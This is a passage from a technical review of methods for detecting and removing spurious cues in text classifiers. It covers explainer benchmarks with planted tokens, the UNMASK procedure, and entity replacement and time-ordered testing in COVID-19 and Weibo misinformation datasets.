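They tried three rules. Under the single-token rule, #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1. Under the token-in-context rule, #0 and #1 have these meanings only if another special token is present. Under the ordered-pair rule, both tokens are present and the first one decides the label. For the rules that need two tokens, the researchers also scattered single tokens among the original texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone predicted nothing. Real shortcuts can also depend on a combination of tokens. Earlier studies had found that BERT classifiers largely ignore the rest of a film review if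 it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", in which "3" means little by itself.

Two checks confirmed that the models used the tokens. On test sets containing only planted texts, every model trained with planted texts was at least 99.7% accurate. Models of the same design trained only on the original data were 50% accurate, so nothing else in those test texts revealed the label. On the original test texts, the planted shortcuts lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so an ordinary test would not have revealed them.

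The main score for an explainer is precision. If *k* is the number of planted tokens per text and *D* is the set of test texts, it is

$$p@k=\frac{1}{k\,|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\bigl|\text{top}_k(x)\cap\text{planted}_k(x)\bigr|$$

Suppose that a pair of tokens decides the label in each of 100 texts. An explainer ranks both tokens in its top two in 40 texts, only one in another 40, and neither in the last 20. It has found 120 of 200 tokens, so its precision is 0.6.

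### The best explainer changes with the model

Bastings and colleagues tested LIME, integrated gradients and two simpler methods. One takes the gradient for each word's embedding and uses its length as the word's score. The other multiplies the gradient by the embedding. They applied all four to BERT and to an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. These are the precision scores for the short film-review sentences:

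| Explainer | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of gradient | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times embedding | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of placeholder symbols | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

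Gradient length was nearly perfect on BERT but found only about half of the paired tokens in the LSTM. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros, a common choice for text, did well on the LSTM but poorly on BERT, where it ranked the planted token first in only 29% of sentences, although that token decided the label in all of them. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 did not help. The BERT result fits poorly with the theory behind integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues designed to correct a flaw in plain gradients.

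Small choices in the settings mattered as much as the choice of explainer. When the researchers averaged the numbers in each gradient instead of taking its length, precision for the single token on BERT fell from 0.99 to about 0.4. They suggest that such averaging explains why another team found planted tokens in only 12–13% of cases. LIME's precision depended on how many altered copies it used. On the toxicity comments, its precision for a single token on BERT was 0.67 with 100 copies and 0.98 with 1,000, but for the token in context it reached only 0.59 even with 3,000.

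For BERT, Bastings and colleagues recommend the length of the gradient. A length is never negative, so it cannot show whether "5G" pushes the classifier's prediction towards fake or real. A developer would need to test an edited version of the post to find the direction. The researchers did not test SHAP, and each score comes from a single trained model.

Planted tokens are also easier to find than real cues such as "5G", because they predict the label perfectly and have no other meaning. An explainer that misses a planted token deserves little trust on that type of model, but one that finds it may still miss "5G". Bastings and colleagues give an example in which explainers disagreed about an ordinary name. In one film-review sentence, "eastwood" got the highest score of any word from the length of the gradient, the lowest from both LIME and gradient times embedding, and a middling one from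 integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names could not tell from these scores whether it did.

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) comes closer to that case with a dataset called ActorCorr, in which actors' names serve as the shortcut. It proposes an explainer that first identifies which of the network's attention heads (the parts that pass information between words) respond to a shortcut, then splits the output of those heads into a score for each word. Like measuring the length of the gradient, this requires access to the inside of the network.

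### Cues that nobody suspects

Bastings and colleagues knew which token to look for, but a developer inspecting a real classifier often has no particular cue in mind. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help in that situation. All of their evidence comes from images (X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs).

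They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They classed the network as spurious if more than 85% of these images moved to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved for every cue and class.

The explainers highlighted the tag when an image contained it, even for normal networks that ignored it. The researchers compared each explanation with an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. On the dog photographs, integrated gradients scored 0.79 for the spurious network and 0.77 for the normal one. Anyone who looked at the highlighted tag would have concluded that both networks depended on it. None of the explainers reliably revealed the blurred background.

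Adebayo and colleagues also ran the explainers on images without the cue, since a developer who does not know about a tag may not pick images that have one. They conclude that these explanations would not have alerted anyone. The similarity scores support this only weakly. For three of the four explainers, the maps from spurious and normal networks had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42, so they did differ by the researchers' own rule of thumb. But two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found a further problem with such scores. On simple drawings of shapes, an explainer that produced pure noise scored 0.965 for finding a known cue, while an ideal one scored 1.

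The experiment with people is more persuasive. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without explanations, the median rating for the classifier that relied on a spurious cue was 4. With highlighted images it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible spurious cues. The median fell to 2 only among participants who had received the warning and used a method that measures the effect of a concept the user names in advance. So explanations made people more doubtful but seldom led them to reject the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf experiment, in which the cue was obvious, had given a more encouraging result.

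Cardozo and colleagues showed that people can overlook a cue that has left traces in the explanations. They trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks for each of three planted cues, then trained another classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it. With highlighted images it was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For images of the affected class, it did well even when the cue was absent. The method is of limited use to a developer with one doubtful classifier, who does not have 200 similar networks known to be spurious or normal to train on.

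It is unclear how far this carries over to text. Words can be counted, so ranking them across thousands of posts may reveal a name that nobody had suspected, which is harder to do with regions of a picture. The closest equivalent in text to a blurred background is probably a house style such as Reuters's, which no single entry in a ranking would represent.

### UNMASK: from a proposed pattern to an edited text

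Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use language models to suggest spurious cues that a developer may not have suspected, and then test each one. Their main example is MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

GPT-4o first reads 5,000 training examples in batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns that might correlate with a label. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. One rule, for example, returns true if the second sentence contains a negation such as "not" or "never". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty rules. For MNLI, this step and the removal of near-duplicates reduced 625 proposed rules to 172.

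The program then filters the rules by running each one on the examples and calculating an odds ratio, which is the odds of a label when the rule is true divided by the odds when it is false. For negation and the label "contradiction", the ratio was 2.86. A rule must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass a significance test on 70% of the examples, then meet both requirements again on the other 30%. The ten best rules go on to the next step.

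So far the procedure has examined only the data. To test whether the classifier uses a pattern, it first looks at examples that contain the pattern but for which the associated label is wrong. If the classifier predicts that label unusually often on these examples, GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The procedure reapplies the rule to confirm that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks whether the correct answer is still the same. The pattern counts as a shortcut if the edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a *p*-value below 0.01.

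| Dataset | Task | Patterns tested by editing | Confirmed for BERT | Confirmed for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | relation between two sentences | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| CivilComments | toxic comments | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| SST-2 | film-review sentences | 5 | 0 | not tested |
| IMDB | film reviews | 8 | 0 | not tested |

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first stages on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. None of the five datasets concerns misinformation.

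On MNLI, the procedure found shortcuts that researchers already knew about. Removing word overlap between the two sentences lowered BERT's probability for "implies" by 11 to 15 points, and removing negation lowered its probability for "contradicts" by about 8. Three patterns that BERT used had no confirmed effect on RoBERTa, a difference that counting words in the dataset could not have shown because both models had trained on the same data.

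As with explainers, a person still has to judge which confirmed patterns are spurious. On CivilComments, six of the ten patterns were lists that included words for groups such as Muslims or Black people, and relying on such words is a well-known fault in toxicity classifiers. But the pattern with the largest effect, 67 points, was the presence of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which is reasonable to rely on because insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic.

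Ravuru and Srivastava read the zeros for film reviews as a sign that the test works, because a word like "terrible" expresses the very sentiment that the classifier should detect. They add that the models have learned to ignore these words, but that does not follow from the zeros. An edit that removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative will normally put another negative expression in its place, so the prediction stays the same even if the classifier relies heavily on such words.

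### Do the patterns it finds help with repair?

To test this, Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only the last layer of BERT on comments balanced by pattern and label. Accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% in the worst of 16 groups, each of which combined a label with an identity such as "Christian" or "female". Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% using groups labelled by hand.

Simpler ways of finding patterns helped less with the same repair. Taking the ten words most strongly associated with a label, or using the language model's proposals without a filter, gave about 65%. Single words that passed UNMASK's statistical filter gave 68.2%. With another repair, which trains the classifier alongside a small model that sees only the suspected patterns, the simple word list did better than UNMASK (69.3% against 66.0%).

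A full run on MNLI costs under $10, so trying the procedure on a misinformation dataset would be cheap. The procedure could easily express a rule such as "the post contains 'Biden'". Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it cannot capture topic or style when no simple rule describes them. It would therefore miss much of what separates Reuters from the fake sites in ISOT.

A reviewer examined 100 accepted edits from MNLI and CivilComments and found that 94 left the correct label unchanged. Edits to misinformation claims would be harder to check than edits to MNLI, where the two sentences contain everything needed to judge the label. Removing a politician's name from a false claim can make it true, and a language model would need the relevant facts to detect this.

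### Detection held up less well than correction

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, and related failures, retested several published methods under harsh conditions. The study covers only image classification with one type of network. They prepared nine versions of five datasets. In eight of the versions, a cue such as a watermark or the tint of a microscope slide was strongly linked to the label, and only eight training images in each of the smallest groups went against that link.

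Repairs based on explanations mostly worked. The uncorrected networks had an average accuracy of 64.7% across the nine versions, with each of the four combinations of class and cue weighted equally. Three repairs that use explanation methods raised this to 84.1%, 78.9% and 75.2%, while two that do not raised it to 71.3% and 68.8%. The 68.8% came from last-layer retraining, which worked best for UNMASK on CivilComments. In this test, it usually had only 32 images to learn from, and the network already classified most of them correctly.

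Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the best repair in six of the nine cases. It alters each image until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then checks whether the correct label has changed too. If only the watermark is different, the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. The teacher in these tests was a network trained on data without the spurious link, used in place of a human expert. A team with only the biased data would need a person to do the checking. The repair did not help on one version of the microscope images, and Delzer and Bender could not work out why.

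Finding the cue was much less reliable. The researchers tested spectral relevance analysis, which groups images by the similarity of their explanations so that a person can look for a suspicious cluster. It gave no usable labels for four of the nine versions, and its labels were consistently accurate only on the simplest dataset, coloured squares. In one version with smiling faces, only 20% of the images it assigned to a rare group belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers marked the clusters by hand. They doubt that someone who did not already know the cue could have marked them.

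The method also found cues that nobody had planted. In the microscope images, it picked out a black bar that appeared only in pictures of healthy tissue, and in photographs of faces, it grouped people by background colour. These findings counted as failures in the experiment, but a developer would have wanted to know about them.

### What a null result permits

Suppose that an explainer gives "5G" a small attribution. How much this counts against a shortcut depends on how often the explainer would have found one. Take a developer who thinks it equally likely that the classifier relies on the word or not, and assume that the explainer wrongly ranks an unused word first 5% of the time. If it finds real shortcuts 98% of the time, as LIME did with single planted tokens in BERT, a null result for one post lowers the probability of a shortcut from 50% to about 2%:

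$$\frac{0.5\times0.02}{0.5\times0.02+0.5\times0.95}\approx0.02$$

Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros found the planted token only 29% of the time, so the same result with this method lowers the probability only to 43%. Examining many posts together is more informative, because a word that ranks first in 29% of the posts containing it will stand out in a count over several hundred such posts.

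Developers can measure the detection rate for their own classifier by planting a token in a copy of the training data, retraining, and running the explainer with the same settings. If the explainer misses the planted token, its failure to flag "5G" in the original classifier is very little evidence that the classifier ignores that word. If it finds the token, a null result on the original classifier is evidence against a single-word shortcut, but not against one that depends on a pair of words or on style.

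Tests on edited texts can also miss a real effect when there are too few pairs. The MNLI pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, combined a word like "always" in the first sentence with one like "never" in the second. UNMASK did not confirm it for either model, and Ravuru and Srivastava think the models probably don't use it. But only 27 edited pairs were available, and the average fall in probability was 7.4 points, larger than for two patterns that the test did confirm for BERT. They calculate that a test of this size would detect such an effect only 34% of the time. With the stricter threshold that UNMASK applies, the figure is about 15%. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of roughly 17 points to a rise of 2.

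One of RoBERTa's null results is much stronger. It concerns pairs with a word like "there" or "is" in the first sentence and "no" or "none" in the second. For these pairs, 78 edits clearly lowered BERT's probability, which shows that the edits can reveal a shortcut. The same edits left RoBERTa's probability almost unchanged, so RoBERTa showed hardly any sign of one.

A null result is therefore most useful when it is stated as a limit on the size of the effect, for example that replacing "5G" changes the probability of "fake" by less than 3 points on average in posts like those tested. Estimating the average effect to within 3 points either way would take about 230 edited pairs, if the effect varies from post to post as much as it did in the "always" and "never" pairs.

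## Country and company names in COVID-19 posts: replacing names with categories

Names of countries and companies can also become spurious cues. One fix is entity replacement, which replaces each name with a general category such as "location". González Silot, Montoro-Montarroso and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement*, tried this on a classifier of COVID-19 posts after SHAP showed that it relied on names.

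They started with Constraint, a competition dataset of 10,700 English posts. Its 5,600 real posts are tweets with useful information about the pandemic, and its 5,100 fake ones come from Twitter, Facebook, WhatsApp and fact-checking websites. The researchers lowercased the text, replaced every link with `$URL$`, and replaced hashtags in much the same way. They then trained a RoBERTa-type classifier, starting from a language model pretrained on 97 million tweets. The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 98.41 on test posts from the same dataset.

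### From link markers to "Rwanda"

SHAP gave high attributions to "URL" and even to the dollar signs around it. In individual posts, it highlighted "cdc" (the US public health agency) and "southern" in a sentence about deaths in the southern states.

The link marker was a useful cue in this dataset. In *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset*, Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021) found that 77% of the occurrences of "url url" (two links in a row) in Constraint were in real posts, while only 52% of all its posts are real. Das, Basak and Dutta (2021) deliberately used such cues by adding a rule based on user names and link domains to their competition entry, and its F1 rose from 0.9831 to 0.9883.

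González Silot and colleagues instead deleted links, emoticons, user names and hashtags (including their text) and retrained the classifier. Macro-F1 fell to 97.80. SHAP's top words were now ordinary English words and names, including "Rwanda", "Tanzania", "Netflix" and "Nicaragua". "Sri Lanka" and "Bolivia" had large attributions in individual posts.

The researchers explain that such names are rare in the dataset and sometimes appear mostly in one class. They ranked words by summing each word's absolute attributions over all posts, the kind of ranking that hid outlet names in Bašić and colleagues' test. A rare name that still ranks high must have a very strong effect in the few posts that contain it.

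Another BERT model, trained to recognise names, replaced "Donald Trump" with PER (person), "CDC" with ORG (organisation), "California" with LOC (location), and other names, such as nationalities and products, with MISC. After the classifier was retrained, its macro-F1 was 96.34. Cleaning had lowered the score by 0.6 points, and entity replacement lowered it by another 1.5. Together they more than doubled the gap to a perfect score, from 1.6 points to 3.7.

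Some strong cues in Constraint are neither links nor names, so neither repair removes them. Murayama and colleagues found "states reported", "update published" and "managed isolation" essentially only in real posts, and "a video" essentially only in fake ones. In a copy of the training data on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets, "states reported" comes from the daily bulletins of a project that tracked US case numbers, and "managed isolation" comes from New Zealand's reports on quarantine. "A video" tends to open a fact-checker's summary of a rumour. These writers' habits may be one reason the repaired classifier still scored above 96 on Constraint.

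Entity replacement also misses any name that the recogniser fails to spot. *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition* (2020) notes that the usual tests of such recognisers share many names with the training data, so they are a poor measure of how well a recogniser handles new names. It also found that names of people and organisations overlap less than names of places, and change more over time. The recogniser is therefore likely to miss a politician or company that has only just become the subject of rumours.

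### Six external tests

A lower score on Constraint is acceptable if the classifier does better elsewhere. González Silot and colleagues tested this with two more collections about COVID-19: CTF, with 45,260 tweets, and COVID-19 Fake News, with 21,379 items. They trained on each of the three datasets in turn and tested on the other two, before and after applying both repairs. The scores are macro-F1:

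| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After | Change in points | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | CTF | 31.49 | 54.00 | +22.51 | +71.5 |
| Constraint | COVID-19 Fake News | 55.04 | 58.98 | +3.94 | +7.2 |
| CTF | Constraint | 26.10 | 66.31 | +40.21 | +154.1 |
| CTF | COVID-19 Fake News | 30.95 | 41.89 | +10.94 | +35.3 |
| COVID-19 Fake News | CTF | 54.16 | 52.93 | −1.23 | −2.3 |
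| COVID-19 Fake News | Constraint | 25.37 | 66.71 | +41.34 | +162.9 |
| Mean | | 37.2 | 56.8 | +19.6 | +71.5 |

Five of the six scores rose and one fell slightly. The paper's main figure is an average improvement of 65.78%, but this miscalculates the rise from 30.95 to 41.89 as 1.29% instead of 35.3%. The corrected average is 71.5%. The paper's discussion gives different percentages, which average about 26% and do not match the F1 scores in its tables. They may come from an earlier run.

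Percentage increases summarise these results poorly because a low starting score inflates them. The rise from 25.37 to 66.71 is an increase of 163%, but the same 41-point rise from 50 would be 83%. The gain of 19.6 points is easier to interpret. It brings the classifiers' average score to 56.8, compared with about 50 for random guessing. Even the classifier with the best repaired score, 66.71, got about a third of posts wrong.

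### Classifiers that were wrong more often than right

Several of the starting scores are so low that they need an explanation of their own. When the two classes are equally large, macro-F1 depends on just two numbers. One is the accuracy *a*. The other, *d*, is the difference between the share of fake posts and the share of real posts that the classifier gets right:

$$\text{macro-F1}=\frac{4a-d^2}{4-d^2}$$

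A classifier that gives every post the same label has *a* = 0.5 and *d* = 1, so it scores 1/3, or 33.3 on the scale used here. This is the lowest possible score for a classifier with an accuracy of at least 50%, and four of the six starting scores are below it.

Two of these four scores are not very informative. CTF is 59% fake, so a classifier that labelled every tweet genuine would score about 29, and one that labelled nearly every tweet genuine could score 31.49. The 30.95 on COVID-19 Fake News is only about a point below what a classifier would score by giving every post the same label, using the label that scores worse.

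On Constraint, however, the classes are nearly equal in size, so by the formula the two macro-F1 scores of about 26 require an accuracy between 25% and 35%. A classifier this far below chance has learned something that separates the classes but applies it backwards. Reversing all its verdicts would have produced a macro-F1 between 60 and 75. The repaired classifiers scored 66.31 and 66.71, so swapping the two labels might have worked just as well as the repairs.

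These two tests account for more than two thirds of the total gain in points. In the other four, the mean rose from 42.9 to 52.0, which is close to random guessing.

One explanation is that a cue points towards fake in one dataset and towards real in another. Links, for example, are more common in Constraint's real posts. If they were associated with fake tweets in CTF, a classifier trained on CTF would have made systematic mistakes on Constraint until the links were removed. González Silot and colleagues do not report how links are distributed in CTF. The compilers of COVID-19 Fake News had already deleted links, so a classifier trained on that dataset could not have learned to use them. It could still have been more likely to label Constraint posts as fake when they contained the unfamiliar link marker, which would have reduced accuracy mostly on real posts.

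The labels may also differ in meaning between the datasets. Constraint's training data includes an accurate post explaining that the Nobel laureate Tasuku Honjo did not say the coronavirus was "not natural". The post is labelled "fake", presumably because it is about a false rumour. Many of CTF's genuine tweets come from health authorities and fact-checking websites, so a similar post there could well be labelled genuine. This difference in labelling would help explain the low starting scores but not the recovery, since neither repair removes the wording of a denial.

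A simpler possibility is a coding mistake, with 1 meaning fake in one dataset and real in another. If the mistake affected both runs, the repaired classifiers' scores would be the misleading ones. If someone corrected it between the runs, the correction alone could have produced a gain of 40 points. No direct evidence supports this, but the paper's overview of the datasets swaps Constraint's counts, listing 5,100 true posts and 5,600 fake ones. A table of how many real and fake posts the classifiers assigned to each label, before and after the repairs, would show whether their predictions had flipped. Reading a few dozen of the misclassified posts would probably show why.

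### Cleaning or entity replacement?

The external tests compare a classifier trained without cleaning or entity replacement to one trained with both, so they cannot show how much entity replacement contributed. Measuring its contribution would take two more versions for each training set, one with only the cleaning and one with only the entity replacement. The researchers also report no SHAP results after entity replacement, so it is unknown whether the classifier had begun to rely on tags such as LOC instead of the names.

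COVID-19 Fake News gives indirect evidence of how much entity replacement lowers a classifier's score. The dataset already lacked hashtags, emojis, user mentions, links, numbers and punctuation, so the cleaning step had little left to remove. Yet after cleaning and entity replacement, the score of the classifier trained on it fell from 99.14 to 90.29 on the dataset's own test posts. Most of that drop presumably came from entity replacement, and it is about six times the 1.5 points lost to entity replacement on Constraint. Names may have been a much stronger cue in this dataset. The recogniser may also have made more mistakes on text without punctuation, and removed ordinary words along with the names.

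Murayama and colleagues had tested entity replacement by itself four years earlier, on Constraint and three other datasets: MultiFC (claims checked by fact-checkers between 2007 and 2015), Horne17 (articles about the 2016 US election) and Celebrity (stories about celebrities). They trained BERT on the four datasets and measured accuracy on each.

| Trained on | Tested on | Original text | Names deleted | Names replaced with categories |
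|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Constraint | 96.0 | 95.9 | 95.0 |
| Constraint | MultiFC | 54.2 | 53.1 | 54.3 |
| Constraint | Horne17 | 56.8 | 58.8 | 56.8 |
| Constraint | Celebrity | 58.0 | 57.0 | 58.0 |
| MultiFC | Constraint | 53.0 | 66.4 | 68.0 |
| Horne17 | Constraint | 48.1 | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| Celebrity | Constraint | 58.3 | 76.3 | 56.8 |

Replacing names gave a classifier trained on Constraint almost no improvement on the other datasets. It helped when Constraint was the test set, but only with two of the three training sets. One likely reason is that Constraint's fake posts are full of famous names. Fake posts contain 98% of the occurrences of "donald trump" and virtually all of those of "bill gates". A classifier that has learned different associations with these names from older news will misjudge many of these posts, and replacing the names prevents that.

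Compared with this, the 22.5-point gain that González Silot and colleagues' Constraint classifier made on CTF looks more like an effect of cleaning than of entity replacement. The comparison is loose because CTF, like Constraint, is about COVID-19, while Murayama and colleagues' external datasets covered other subjects.

The category tags could themselves become spurious cues. Murayama and colleagues found that people's names tended to go with the fake label in all four of their datasets, so a classifier could learn that PER means fake. This rule would carry over between datasets and raise the external scores without making the classifier any better at detecting misinformation. Their results suggest that this was not the main effect. Deleting the names gave nearly the same gains as tagging them for the classifiers trained on MultiFC and Horne17. For the classifier trained on Celebrity, deletion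 gave a far larger gain, while the tags did slightly worse than the original text.

Hiding names does the least harm when they have no bearing on the right answer. *Rethinking the Authorship Verification Experimental Setups* (2021) replaced names in a task where a program decides whether the same person wrote two texts. Training without names clearly improved results on other collections of text. A name in such a text mostly reveals its subject, which doesn't indicate who wrote it, but in a post about COVID-19 the name is often part of the claim.

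### "LOC approved the use of chlorine dioxide"

One of the posts in which SHAP highlighted a country reads "Bolivia approved the use of chlorine dioxide amid the fight against covid-19". Chlorine dioxide is a bleach-like disinfectant that is unsafe to drink and does not cure COVID-19. But the post is about a political decision, and Bolivia's parliament did approve the chemical's use.

In July 2020, Reuters reported in *Bolivians try chlorine dioxide for COVID-19, despite health ministry warnings* that Bolivia's Senate had backed chlorine dioxide as a treatment. The lower house followed on August 5, according to Polygraph. A fact-check published by BOOM dates the law to October. *Pseudoscience in the Times of Crisis* (Mostajo-Radji, 2021) compares 16 Latin American countries and finds that only Bolivia's congress approved the treatment. A commission of Peru's congress considered it but did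 not approve it. In Chile and Argentina, the proposals never reached a debate.

After entity replacement, the post about Bolivia and the same post about Peru both begin "LOC approved the use of chlorine dioxide", so the classifier has to give them the same probability of being fake. If someone wrote this sentence about each of the 16 countries, a classifier would do best by labeling all 16 identical texts fake. It would be right about 15 of them, an accuracy of 94%, but wrong about Bolivia, where the claim is true.

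Entity replacement also makes counterfactual edits of names useless. Changing "Bolivia" to "Peru" cannot affect the score, because the classifier receives the same text for both versions. But this edit makes a true sentence false, so a classifier that could judge the claim should change its verdict.

The original classifier was probably not evaluating the claim either. If it had learned from a few posts that "Bolivia" tends to go with one label, the word would have pushed its prediction the same way in a post about Bolivian football. In that case, replacing the name removes a spurious cue without losing any real knowledge. Replacement does more harm to a system that has information about what Bolivia's congress decided, or can look it up. Less drastic repairs are also possible, such as modelling the effect of names separately from the rest of the text.

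### Tags that keep track of which name is which

Systems that compare a claim with evidence need some information about names, but not necessarily the names themselves. *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification* (Suntwal, Paul and colleagues, 2019) addresses this task, in which a model classifies a set of sentences as supporting a claim, refuting it or doing neither. Delexicalisation means replacing words with indicators of their class, and entity replacement is one form of it.

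The researchers had good reason to try replacing names with categories. In one early experiment, 31 of the 34 statements containing "American Author" had the same label. When a model misjudged claims from an unfamiliar dataset, the words it weighted most heavily were mostly nouns, and 43% of the noun phrases were named entities.

They compared deleting names, replacing them with plain categories, and replacing them with numbered categories. With numbered categories, the first organisation in a claim becomes "organization-c1" wherever it appears, including in the evidence. A name that appears only in the evidence gets an "e" tag, such as "location-e1".

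The two datasets were FEVER, which pairs claims with sentences from Wikipedia, and the Fake News Challenge, which has its own claims and evidence. The table shows accuracy in per cent. In the last column, the figure for the original text is calculated from the improvement the researchers report.

| Treatment of names | Trained and tested on FEVER | Trained on FEVER, tested on Fake News Challenge | Trained on Fake News Challenge, tested on FEVER |
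|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 83.4 | 48.9 | about 41 |
| Deleted | 75.3 | 40.2 | 33.3 |
| Plain categories | 76.2 | 46.3 | 35.7 |
| Numbered categories | 82.3 | 53.6 | 46.5 |

Plain categories lowered accuracy across datasets in both directions compared with the original text, although Suntwal and colleagues write that all their masking approaches improved it. Plain categories also lowered accuracy on FEVER itself by seven points. Numbered categories raised accuracy across datasets by about five points in both directions and lowered it on FEVER by only one point.

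The Bolivian example shows why the numbers matter. Suppose the claim is that Bolivia approved chlorine dioxide, and the evidence is a sentence about a decision in Peru. With plain categories, both countries become "location", and the evidence seems to be about the country in the claim. With numbered categories, Bolivia becomes "location-c1" and Peru becomes "location-e1", so the labels show that the evidence is about a different country. The model needs no information about either country to use these labels, which leaves it little opportunity to learn that claims about Bolivia are usually false.

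The method depends on the recogniser finding a name every time it occurs. In Suntwal and colleagues' example, the software tagged "Airbus A380" in the claim but missed "A380" in the evidence, so the model could not identify them as the same aircraft. The method also needs evidence to compare with the claim. González Silot and colleagues' classifier takes only the post as input, so a numbered tag could at most show that the post mentions the same country twice.

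## Names whose link to fake news reverses over time

Entity replacement stops a classifier from using any name. In *Generalizing to the Future*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) focused on names that appear mostly in real news for years and then mostly in fake news. In their data from Weibo, a Chinese social network, 3% of posts mentioning Donald Trump were fake in 2010–2017 and 67% in 2018. For the footballer Lionel Messi, the share rose from 0% to 89%. Their remedy, ENDEF, trains a second model on the names alone and discards it before the classifier is deployed.

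### Ten names before and after the end of 2017

Zhu and colleagues found these links by counting:

| Name | Share fake, 2010–2017 | Share fake, 2018 | Change in points | Posts, 2010–2017 | Posts, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lionel Messi | 0% | 89% | +89 | 8 | 95 |
| Donald Trump | 3% | 67% | +64 | 29 | 144 |
| McDonald's | 54% | 100% | +46 | 24 | 53 |
| Huawei | 0% | 23% | +23 | 21 | 43 |
| Apple | 62% | 74% | +12 | 66 | 86 |
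| Beijing | 51% | 32% | −19 | 543 | 197 |
| Jack Ma | 57% | 30% | −27 | 28 | 10 |
| Hong Kong | 73% | 27% | −46 | 212 | 59 |
| Samsung | 65% | 11% | −54 | 54 | 9 |
| Nanjing | 69% | 8% | −61 | 158 | 51 |

The two most striking reversals start from very few posts. Trump's 3% is one fake post out of 29, and Messi's 0% is none out of eight. Even if those eight were an ideal random sample, the true share of fakes could have been as high as 37% at the 95% confidence level. That is still far below the later 89%, so the change is probably real. But 2018 was a World Cup year, and the 95 later posts may be versions of far fewer stories.

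Hong Kong and Nanjing are better evidence that links can reverse, because each has more than 150 early posts. Their links changed in the opposite direction, from mostly fake to mostly real. The share of fake posts in the whole collection fell only from 25% to 20%, which is too little to explain this. A change in how the compilers gathered posts could still explain it.

The ten names are examples, and Zhu and colleagues do not report how often a name's link to fake news reverses in general. The ten names together appear in at most 12% of the posts from 2018, so a classifier that handled all of them perfectly would still depend on other cues for most posts.

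### What an explainer could have shown in 2017

By the same arithmetic as in the 5G example, a bag-of-words model that used only the word "Trump" would have learned a weight of ln(1/28), or about −3.3, from the earlier posts and ln(96/48), or about +0.7, from the 2018 posts. In 2017, an explainer applied to the model trained on the earlier posts would have correctly given "Trump" a large negative attribution. It would not have revealed that the link was about to change, because an explainer examines the classifier and the change took place in the news. The attribution would have stayed the same even on posts from 2018, and only the new labels would have shown that it now had the wrong sign.

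A developer in 2017 could still have used attributions to list the names that the classifier relied on most, then counted the labels for each name by year. A name would have been an unreliable cue if its share of fakes had already changed sharply once, or if its link to fake news was based on only 29 posts.

Zhu and colleagues did not apply an explainer to their classifiers before adding ENDEF, so it is unclear how strongly the classifiers relied on the names in the table. Trump's name appeared in only 29 of the 10,221 training posts, so a neural network may have learned little about it. In that case, the reversal of the name's link to fake news would have had little effect on accuracy.

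### Testing on later news

Zhu and colleagues used a time-ordered split, in which every training text is older than every test text. They trained on Weibo posts from 2010–2017 and tested on 3,711 posts from 2018. A random split would have hidden the problem by putting posts from 2018 in the training set too. They also split GossipCop, the celebrity part of FakeNewsNet, by time.

Classifiers usually score lower on time-ordered splits than on random ones. *It's about Time* (2023) compared the two on several collections of rumours, and all the models did better on the random splits. The difference was around 10% on PHEME and Weibo, which have thousands of posts, and much larger on Twitter15 and Twitter16, which have hundreds. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023) reports that one network's accuracy on Twitter15 was at least 39.4%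 lower with time-ordered splits, whether it was trained on older posts and tested on newer ones or the reverse. It also found that the models did well only on test posts that closely resembled training posts. Much of the drop on Twitter15 may therefore come from having fewer near-copies of training posts in the test set, rather than from names whose link to fake news reversed.

A time-ordered test can also miss a shortcut. When Verma split ISOT by date, performance hardly fell, although the same classifiers did worse on unfamiliar subjects and failed on LIAR. Reuters' style changed little over the period, so it predicted the label as well at the end as at the beginning.

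Zhu and colleagues decided when to stop training by using validation posts from 2018, the same year as the test posts. A developer at the end of 2017 would not have had those validation posts, so the test was somewhat easier than real forecasting.

### Training a model on the names alone

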